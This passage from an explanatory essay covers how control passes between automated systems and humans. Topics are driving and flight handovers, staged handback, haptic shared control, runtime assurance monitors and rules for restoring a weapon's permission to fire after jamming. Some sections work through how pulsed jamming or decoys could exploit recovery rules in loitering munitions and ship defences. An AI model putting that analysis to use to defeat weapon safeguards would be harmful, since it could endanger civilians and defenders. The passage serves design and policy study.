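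With a milder fault, the capacity-based alert came 6.2 seconds after the fault and the late one after 10. Error rose by almost the same amount with all three alerts, and only three people took part, so this test can't show which timing is best.

Remaining capacity can also be misleading. When the autopilot flew alone after the severe fault, it had more capacity left on average than in any of the runs with a human, but it also had the largest tracking error. Eraslan and colleagues explain that it was not using the controls effectively. A display that showed only remaining capacity could have reassured a pilot while the autopilot was failing.

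The participants knew that a fault was coming and responded to the sound in about a second. The experiment therefore supports at most a short delay before an alert, and only for people who are already paying attention, not for a driver who is reading.

### Returning control in parts

A system that handles many things can return control of them to a human a few at a time. In the Dutch naval design, for example, an operator could take back one group of aircraft while the computer kept control of the rest.

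Suppose that an operator has to take back $n$ tracks and needs $s$ seconds to assess each one. The computer returns them in groups of $k$, and sends the next group when the operator has finished the last. If a returned track has nobody looking after it until the operator has assessed it, the total neglect in track-seconds is

$$\frac{s\,n\,(k+1)}{2}.$$

With 12 tracks and 8 seconds for each, this gives:

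| Tracks returned at a time | Time to return everything | Total neglect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96 seconds | 624 track-seconds |
| 3 | 96 seconds | 192 track-seconds |
| 1 | 96 seconds | 96 track-seconds |

Smaller groups greatly reduce the neglect without making the handover longer. However, the computer must be able to handle the remaining tracks for most of the 96 seconds, which it can't do if its radar data has failed. The operator also has to know at every moment which tracks are theirs. The computer should hand back tracks that affect each other, such as those of two aircraft on crossing paths, at the same time, because otherwise the operator and the computer could each move one aircraft into the path of the other.

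#### Consulting the human

Sometimes an automated system needs only one decision from a person. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* (Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg) proposes a design for highly automated systems in which the automation prompts the human for a decision when it reaches a limit, then carries out that decision itself.

One example is a future air traffic control centre where the automation keeps aircraft apart and the controller makes longer-term plans. Two aircraft at the same altitude are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other, which is too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly to the right, but this would take it too near the border of the neighbouring sector. Turning left is allowed but makes the route longer. A human controller might call a colleague in the next sector for permission to fly near the border. The automation estimates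 that this would probably be fine, but it has neither the authority nor the means to ask.

The process has four steps:

1. The automation identifies that it needs help.
2. It decides whether, when and how to present the problem.
3. The controller reads the question and responds.
4. The automation carries out the solution.

Nylin and colleagues say that the level of detail should match the controller's role and stay the same, so that the controller knows what to expect. In this case the controller has to weigh a shorter route against the rule about the border, and doesn't need to work out headings and turning points. But the timing should adapt to what the controller is doing, so the automation has to monitor the controller as well as the traffic.

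The last point at which the aircraft can turn limits how long the question can wait. Suppose the aircraft will reach that point in four minutes, and the controller may need 90 seconds to read the question, call the neighbouring sector and answer. The automation then has two and a half minutes to find a quiet moment to ask it.

This approach mainly reduces the effort of rebuilding situation awareness, since the controller doesn't have to reconstruct the whole situation to answer one question. However, a controller who sees only two options may not think of a third. The approach also depends on the automation recognising that it has reached a limit and still being able to carry out the controller's answer. Nylin and colleagues developed the concept with a single scripted scenario in a simulator, using automation that does not exist yet. The scenario shows how the design would work, but not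 whether controllers would make better or faster decisions with it.

Eraslan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a damaged aircraft. The autopilot keeps flying while the pilot assesses the fault and uses a lever to set how far the autopilot should relax its targets to keep some control capacity in reserve.

#### Transferring control through touch

In *haptic shared control*, the person and the machine both apply forces to the same steering wheel or stick, so each can sense the other's input. Baltzer and colleagues used this to transfer control gradually in a system called H-Mode, modelled on a rider and a horse. With a tight rein, the driver steers and the automation assists. With a loose rein, the automation does most of the steering and the driver chooses manoeuvres such as changing lanes. With a secured rein, the driver can let go and do something else for a while.

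The driver can switch modes by changing their grip on a side-stick with force sensors. A tight grip gives the driver more control ("tight rein"), and a looser grip gives the automation more ("loose rein"). The grip thresholds have hysteresis, so the driver doesn't have to hold an exact pressure. During a change from tight to loose rein, arrows appear on a screen and the stick vibrates faster and faster until the change is complete.

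Returns of control are "interlocked", meaning the system first checks whether the driver can take over. If a driver asks to take back control (the "tight rein" mode) with their hands off the stick, the system gives a warning and holds the transfer. If the automation must hand back control and the driver doesn't respond, it performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

Twenty people aged 19 to 34 tried the system in a driving simulator. When asked whether they were mostly aware of which mode they were in, they gave an average rating of 5.35 on a scale from 1 to 7. The standard deviation was 1.93, so some were probably much less sure. The participants rated the loose rein as very comfortable, at 6.1. Baltzer and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and say they still need experiments to determine how fast the transitions should be. They don't report how steadily people drove after a transfer.

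Grip may also be a poor sign of readiness in an emergency. A startled driver is likely to hold on tightly, which would give them more control when they may be least able to use it.

### Sharing or trading control

If drivers always shared control with the automation, they would never need to take over suddenly. De Winter and colleagues at Delft debate whether sharing control is better than trading it. They start from six common problems with automation. People lose track of the situation or the mode, lose their skills, have too much or too little to do, change their behaviour in response to the automation, rely on it when they shouldn't, or fail to use it when they should.

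One author argues that haptic shared control can remedy these problems in cars. A driver who always steers with the machine's help has no separate task to leave and doesn't have to reach for the wheel. If the automation suddenly reaches its limits, the driver may feel the guiding force change and can correct the error. Abbink and colleagues argued in earlier work that haptic shared control aims to keep people involved in this way, not to improve their performance.

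Another author replies that traded control is the most promising way to make roads safer. Automatic emergency braking is an example of traded control, because the machine takes over only for the few seconds when the driver is too late. The driver does all the ordinary driving and so stays in practice. With shared control, drivers also lose one of the main attractions of automation, since they have to keep steering and can't do anything else. In an earlier review, de Winter and Dodou found that shared control improves performance only slightly compared with manual driving.

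Whether automation erodes skill is hard to settle. In a 1958 experiment, people practised keeping a model aircraft level and returned to the task one or two years later. They did worse in the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of their practice. But de Winter and colleagues say there is little experimental evidence that automation itself causes this kind of decline. A proper test would have to compare people who use the automation with others who agree to do without it for a long time.

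The paper concludes that trading control works better in simple environments and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones. This seems reasonable. On an empty motorway the automation rarely needs help, so constant steering would burden the driver for little benefit. In busier traffic it needs help more often, and each takeover would be harder. But the conclusion rests mostly on argument, because only a few experiments have compared sharing and trading directly.

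Regulation 157 fits this conclusion. It allows traded control only on roads that are fairly simple by design, and its optional fading support lets the driver and the car share the steering briefly after a transfer. A design can therefore use traded control for most of a journey and shared control only during the handover.

### What a procedure cannot fix

No procedure can help if the time budget is shorter than the fastest takeover that people can reliably manage. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead has less than three seconds before it hits it. If the car brakes at once, it must decelerate at 6.5 m/s² to stop in time, which a good car can do on a dry road. If it instead alerted the driver, who braked after only one second, it would have to decelerate at more than 10 m/s², which most cars can't do.

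Regulation 157 requires the car to deal with an imminent collision itself. The car may brake as hard as it can and delay giving the driver control until the danger has passed. Designers give the car this authority in advance because there is no time to decide it on the road.

A system that can hold a fallback state can give a person more time to take over. A car that has stopped off the carriageway can wait indefinitely. But a fallback needs working equipment. After a severe failure, Regulation 157 lets the car start the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately, and allows for the possibility that the car can no longer meet all the requirements. A fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the parts most likely to have failed. An autopilot that loses its airspeed readings could, in principle, hold the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust steady, because neither requires an airspeed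 measurement. This would not be safe for long, but on flight 447 the airspeed readings on the left-hand display were wrong for less than half a minute.

A ship under missile attack may have no safe state to hold, so the crew has to set the limits of automatic fire beforehand. Attackers may also exploit a fallback. If a drone hovers whenever it loses its radio link, they can stop it by jamming the signal.

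There is little published evidence on how well handovers work in defence systems, though armed forces may have run unpublished tests. The naval and army studies described earlier were small, and none of their participants faced a real attack or took over after hours of uneventful watch. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call on defence agencies to validate new systems with real operators. Their timetable sets tests of people and machines working together under real operational conditions for 2029–2030. To be useful, these tests should include unexpected takeovers late in a long shift and measure performance until it returns to normal, not just the first response.

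## Restoring machine permissions after they are withdrawn

Giving control back to a human is different from giving a machine back a permission it has lost. For example, a car that stops under Regulation 157 because its driver ignored a takeover demand has lost its permission to drive itself, but nobody has taken over the driving. The two can change together or separately:

| Event | Does a human take control? | Does the machine lose a permission? |
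|---|---|---|
| A pilot switches off the autopilot to land by hand | Yes | No, the pilot can switch it back on |
| An automated car stops because its driver hasn't responded | No | Yes |
| An armed drone loses its radio link and keeps circling, but may no longer fire | No | Yes |
| An experimental AI pilot leaves its flight limits and a human pilot takes over | Yes | Yes |

Two test aircraft at Edwards Air Force Base in California also work this way, according to *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023).

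A machine that can drop to a fallback state can lose a permission without a person having to take over. If every withdrawal required a takeover, designers would have a reason to withdraw permissions slowly, because each one would bring the full burden of restoring human control. In Burak Oktenli's June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, an autonomous system can act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort, and only handing over the decision needs a person who is ready.

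### Fast withdrawal and slow recovery

In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli asks what conditions a weapon should have to meet before it regains a permission. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while it searches for a target. Its radio link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so the software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or the weapon receives one clean position reading. If the software uses the same threshold to withdraw and restore permission, the weapon may be free to attack again after a single good reading.

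He recommends that permissions "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". One reason is chattering, which he calls "permission flapping" when it affects what a weapon may do. Hysteresis would deal with fluctuations caused by ordinary noise, but an opponent can also produce them on purpose. An opponent who knows that permission returns with the first clean signal can choose when the weapon may fire, for instance by pausing the jamming just as a decoy comes into view.

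The difference in speed is appropriate for most strikes, where a delay does less harm than a mistaken attack, but not for a ship defending itself against an incoming missile.

The proposal has four parts.

**Evidence for each class of action.** Designers list what must be true before the machine may navigate, transmit, track a target, recommend an attack or carry one out. Oktenli gives no worked list, but one for a loitering munition might look like this:

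| Action | Evidence required | After losing the link and satellite navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Any working estimate of position | Allowed |
| Track a target | A working camera | Allowed |
| Recommend an attack to the operator | A steady track and a working link | Not allowed |
| Attack | Confirmed identity, an accurate position and recent operator approval | Not allowed |

**Separate rules for loss and recovery.** If a mandatory condition fails, the machine loses the permission immediately. It regains the permission only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these.

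Permission should not carry over if the evidence behind it, such as the target track, the navigation data or the software version, changes before the weapon acts. Oktenli also includes the sensor frame among the things that must not change. Taken literally, this is too strict, because with a camera taking 30 frames a second, every permission would lapse within a thirtieth of a second. Designers would have to decide how much change is acceptable, such as a target moving along its predicted path. The rule is easier to apply to software versions, where it is consistent with the legal argument in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* that a system needs a new weapons review once its functions have changed beyond a certain threshold.

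Testers usually ask whether jamming or decoys fool the system's target recognition. To test the recovery rule, Oktenli wants them also to plot which permissions the system holds during an attack, and to check whether pulsed interference can make it switch back and forth or regain a permission too early. He notes that a US Defense Department manual already calls for tests under electronic attack and in degraded states, but says it doesn't make permissions over time a standard measurement.

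This is one researcher's argument, and the article reports no experiments. Oktenli's *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026) presents a design that calculates a recovery score between 0 and 1 from five kinds of evidence: the trend in sensor trust, the integrity of the audit record, operator confirmation, whether the anomaly has cleared, and the time since the permission was lost. The score determines which of four stages of re-entry the system has reached, so permissions can return gradually. Oktenli ran more than 27,000 simulated trials, but he describes the software as a research artifact and lists the lack of tests with real hardware as one of its gaps. He also has a stake in the idea, since his testbed's page, *Research Platform*, refers to patent disclosures for the same designs.

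### The precedent in runtime assurance

*Runtime assurance* is a more developed version of this idea, which engineers use for machines whose main controller is too complex to verify. A monitor watches the system and switches to a simple, verified backup controller when a safety boundary is near. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) why the monitor must switch before the system reaches the boundary, while the backup can still work. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

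The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which protects pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By June 2023 the system had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to Castrejon.

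Designs differ in how the main controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a system *unlatched* if it switches back as soon as the danger condition ends, and *latched* if it waits for a separate release condition. That condition could be a fixed time, a particular state of the machine, or a decision by a human who has assessed the problem. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path that clears the terrain, and then returns control. Hobbs and colleagues list no requirement that it first check whether the pilot is conscious.

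If Auto GCAS returns control too early and the aircraft dives again, the monitor can intervene again, so the mistake usually leads only to another switch. If a weapon regains permission to fire too early, any shot it fires can't be undone, so it needs a stricter return condition than Auto GCAS does.

For a long time, researchers paid more attention to switching away from the complex controller than to switching back. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that the backup in the traditional design stays in control forever. They add a way to switch back and a way to retrain the neural network that caused the problem. Without some correction, the controller may repeat its mistake when it regains control. But retraining creates a new version of the software, and under Oktenli's rule the old version's permission could not carry over to it.

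### The return condition

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give a formal rule for both switches, which they tested on drones and in simulation. Let $S$ be the set of safe states, and suppose the monitor checks the system every $\Delta$ seconds. Let $\text{Reach}(s, t)$ be every state the system could get to from state $s$ within $t$ seconds, whatever the complex controller does. The monitor switches to the simple controller when

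$$\text{Reach}(s, 2\Delta) \not\subseteq S.$$

It looks two intervals ahead because one may pass before the next check and another before the simple controller acts. The complex controller may return only when the system is in a smaller set $R$, chosen so that

$$\text{Reach}(s, 2\Delta) \subseteq S \quad \text{for every } s \in R.$$

The simple controller must also keep the system inside $S$ and eventually bring it into $R$. Desai and colleagues prove that a system stays safe if it starts safely and meets these conditions. They assume nothing about the quality of the complex controller.

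As an example with one variable, let $x$ be a drone's distance in metres from a line it must not cross, so that it is safe when $x \ge 0$. No controller can move it faster than 2 metres per second, and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds. Within two intervals the drone could get 2 metres closer to the line, so the monitor switches to the simple controller when

$$x - 2 \times 2 \times 0.5 < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x < 2.$$

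The complex controller may return when $x \ge r$, where $r$ must be at least 2. The proof therefore allows the same threshold for both switches, but a wider margin is needed to give the complex controller time to do useful work before it loses control again.

Suppose the complex controller is so bad that it always flies the drone straight at the line at full speed. When a check finds the drone 1 metre from the line, the simple controller takes over and backs it away at 0.5 metres per second.

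| Return threshold $r$ | Complex controller keeps control for | Simple controller then needs | Switches per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 0.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 48 |
| 3 metres | 1 second | 4 seconds | 24 |
| 4 metres | 1.5 seconds | 6 seconds | 16 |
| 6 metres | 2.5 seconds | 10 seconds | About 10 |

With this controller, a wider margin reduces the switching but not the complex controller's share of the time, which is 20% in every row. With a better controller, a wide margin delays the work. If the drone is working 3 metres from the line and a gust pushes it in to 1.5 metres, a threshold of 6 metres means it has to back away to twice its working distance before it can carry on. Desai and colleagues leave the best choice of margin to future work.

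The simple controller must bring the system into the return set as well as keep it safe. A drone that only hovers 1 metre from the line is safe, but it never reaches the return set, so the complex controller never regains control. Similarly, a weapon that stops using its sensors when it loses permission to fire can't collect the evidence it needs to regain that permission.

A return rule can also include a timer. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, designed one for a delivery robot on a pavement about two metres wide. The complex controller may run only if

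$$x' \in X_S \quad \text{and} \quad t \ge t_0 + T_d,$$

where $x'$ is the robot's predicted next state, $X_S$ the region in which the simple controller can keep it stable and safe, $t_0$ the time of the last switch to the simple controller and $T_d$ a dwell time. The timer gives the robot time to settle, but waiting alone is not enough, because the predicted state must also be safe.

Runtime assurance supports the general form of Oktenli's proposal, but its proofs don't apply to a weapon under electronic attack. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's estimate of its own state is accurate to within fixed limits. If its position could be wrong by up to a metre, adding a metre to both thresholds would restore the guarantee, but no fixed allowance is enough when an opponent can make the reading wrong by any amount.

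### Jamming that keeps a weapon inactive

If a weapon loses permissions when its sensors degrade, an opponent can stay safe from it by jamming it continuously. Oktenli raises this objection himself and replies that leaving permissions unchanged wouldn't defeat the jamming either, since the weapon would attack on poor evidence.

He recommends planning a useful reduced mode before the mission. A weapon not permitted to attack could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area. The reduced mode could also let a weapon keep permission to attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, but require fresh outside confirmation for other targets.

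Most of that list helps the weapon's own side but leaves the opponent safe. A munition that can follow a tank but isn't allowed to attack it has been defeated for the moment. Only the exception for certain targets answers the objection, and it works only if the sensors really are independent. A radio jammer doesn't affect an infrared camera, for example, but a good decoy may fool both the camera and a radar. More generally, Al-Eryani (2026) proves in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that if an opponent can corrupt enough of a monitor's measurements, the monitor must give up either safety or availability.

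How much an attacker gains depends on which evidence the rules require. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that drones operating without a constant link to a human have become fairly common in Ukraine. Such drones would be useless under a rule that withdrew every permission when the link dropped, but not under one that withdrew only the permission to choose new targets.

Slow recovery also reduces the amount of jamming this kind of attack needs. Suppose that a weapon needs an unbroken period of good evidence to regain permission, and that a one-second pulse of jamming is enough to interrupt it. If permission returns immediately, the attacker has to jam all the time to keep the weapon inactive. If recovery takes 5 seconds, jamming for about 17% of the time is enough, and if it takes 30 seconds, about 3% is enough. Oktenli argues against quick recovery because intermittent interference can take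 fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, but the same point also counts against slow recovery.

Requiring a total amount of good evidence within a window, rather than an unbroken run, would reduce the problem. If the weapon needed 27 good seconds out of the last 30, instead of 30 in a row, an attacker would have to jam for at least 4 seconds in every 30, or about 13% of the time, to keep permission from being restored. The weapon would still lose permission during each pulse, but an isolated pulse would no longer restart the whole wait.

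### Slow recovery during a mass attack

A defence that is waiting to regain permission can't fire. In the earlier ship example, the missile appears 20 km away and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. Suppose a data link fails for two seconds just as the missile appears, which withdraws permission for automatic fire but doesn't affect the radar. Permission must return before the last useful launch, so recovery can take at most 38 seconds against a missile flying at 300 m/s, 18 seconds at 450 m/s and 8 seconds at 600 m/s. An attacker who can cause the fault will try to time it to the missiles' arrival.

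Oktenli accepts that one recovery time can't suit every system. He says a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. He wants requirements to specify the process rather than a single number, which is sensible but does not remove the trade-off.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why. Let $q_0$ be the chance that evidence which has just become good again is false, and suppose this chance shrinks by a factor of $e^{-R/\tau}$ if the evidence stays good for $R$ seconds. Let $F$ be the harm of restoring permission on false evidence and $k$ the harm of each second of waiting. The expected harm is

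$$F q_0 e^{-R/\tau} + kR,$$

which is lowest when

$$R = \tau \ln\!\left(\frac{F q_0}{k\tau}\right).$$

(If this is negative, permission should return at once.) Take $q_0 = 0.2$, $\tau = 5$ seconds and $F = 100$.

| System | Harm per second of waiting | Best recovery time | Chance that the evidence is still false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition near civilians | 0.1 | 18.4 seconds | 0.5% |
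| Ship under attack | 2 | 3.5 seconds | 10% |

If the ship used the munition's recovery time, it would regain permission 20.4 seconds after the missile appeared, just too late against the one flying at 450 m/s. With its own recovery time, the ship can fire in time, but it is 20 times as likely as the munition to regain permission on false evidence. Setting the recovery time by mission shifts the remaining risk to where it does less harm on balance.

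The mission can also change while the setting stays the same, as it did for the Patriot crews in Iraq. A short recovery time chosen for a mass attack would become dangerous if nobody lengthened it afterwards.

Another assumption in the model is that false evidence tends to become easier to detect with time. That is reasonable for a temporary fault, but an opponent who can send a convincing false signal for 5 seconds may be able to send it for 50. A second source of information protects against that kind of deception better than a longer wait does.

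### Restoring permission by hand

An operator may have information the machine lacks, such as that the interference came from a friendly ship and has stopped. Waiting out the full recovery time would then serve no purpose. Oktenli includes fresh operator input among the possible grounds for recovery, and his CARA design counts operator confirmation as one of five kinds of evidence, but he doesn't settle whether that confirmation should be enough on its own.

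Whether an operator should be able to restore a permission depends on why it is missing. In the drone example, the complex controller has lost permission to fly the drone because the drone is too close to the line. Restoring the permission at 1 metre wouldn't move the drone further away, so the system should refuse. If the permission is missing because the machine can't confirm something, such as a target's identity, a person with better information can provide the confirmation.

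The information has to be independent, though. Suppose that after a disturbance, the machine's evidence makes its identification of a target 80% likely to be right (odds of 4 to 1). Another ship's radar then supports the identification, and such support is ten times as likely if the identification is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise to 40 to 1, or about 98%. An operator who looks only at the same machine's display adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 80%. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado was in a similar position.

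Before restoring a permission, a person would therefore need to know:

- which condition failed, and whether it has recovered or is still failing;
- what a source outside the affected equipment shows;
- whether friendly forces or civilians are in the area;
- exactly what the machine will be free to do, and for how long.

Restoring a permission is easier than a takeover in one respect, because the person doesn't have to steer or fly anything and has no settling stage. But the person still needs the same understanding of the situation, which takes time to gain. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the campaign group ARI, calls for US law to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exclusions for time-critical defences. It warns that an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds may not be enough. Most operators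 in the ship example would need longer to judge a single engagement, let alone to decide whether to trust a system that had just failed.

An immediate restoration should therefore cover one class of action for a short time, and end at once if another mandatory condition fails. In a mass attack, even reading the list above could take too long. The captain would have to decide beforehand which failed conditions an operator may override, and make sure the independent source is already on the operator's screen.
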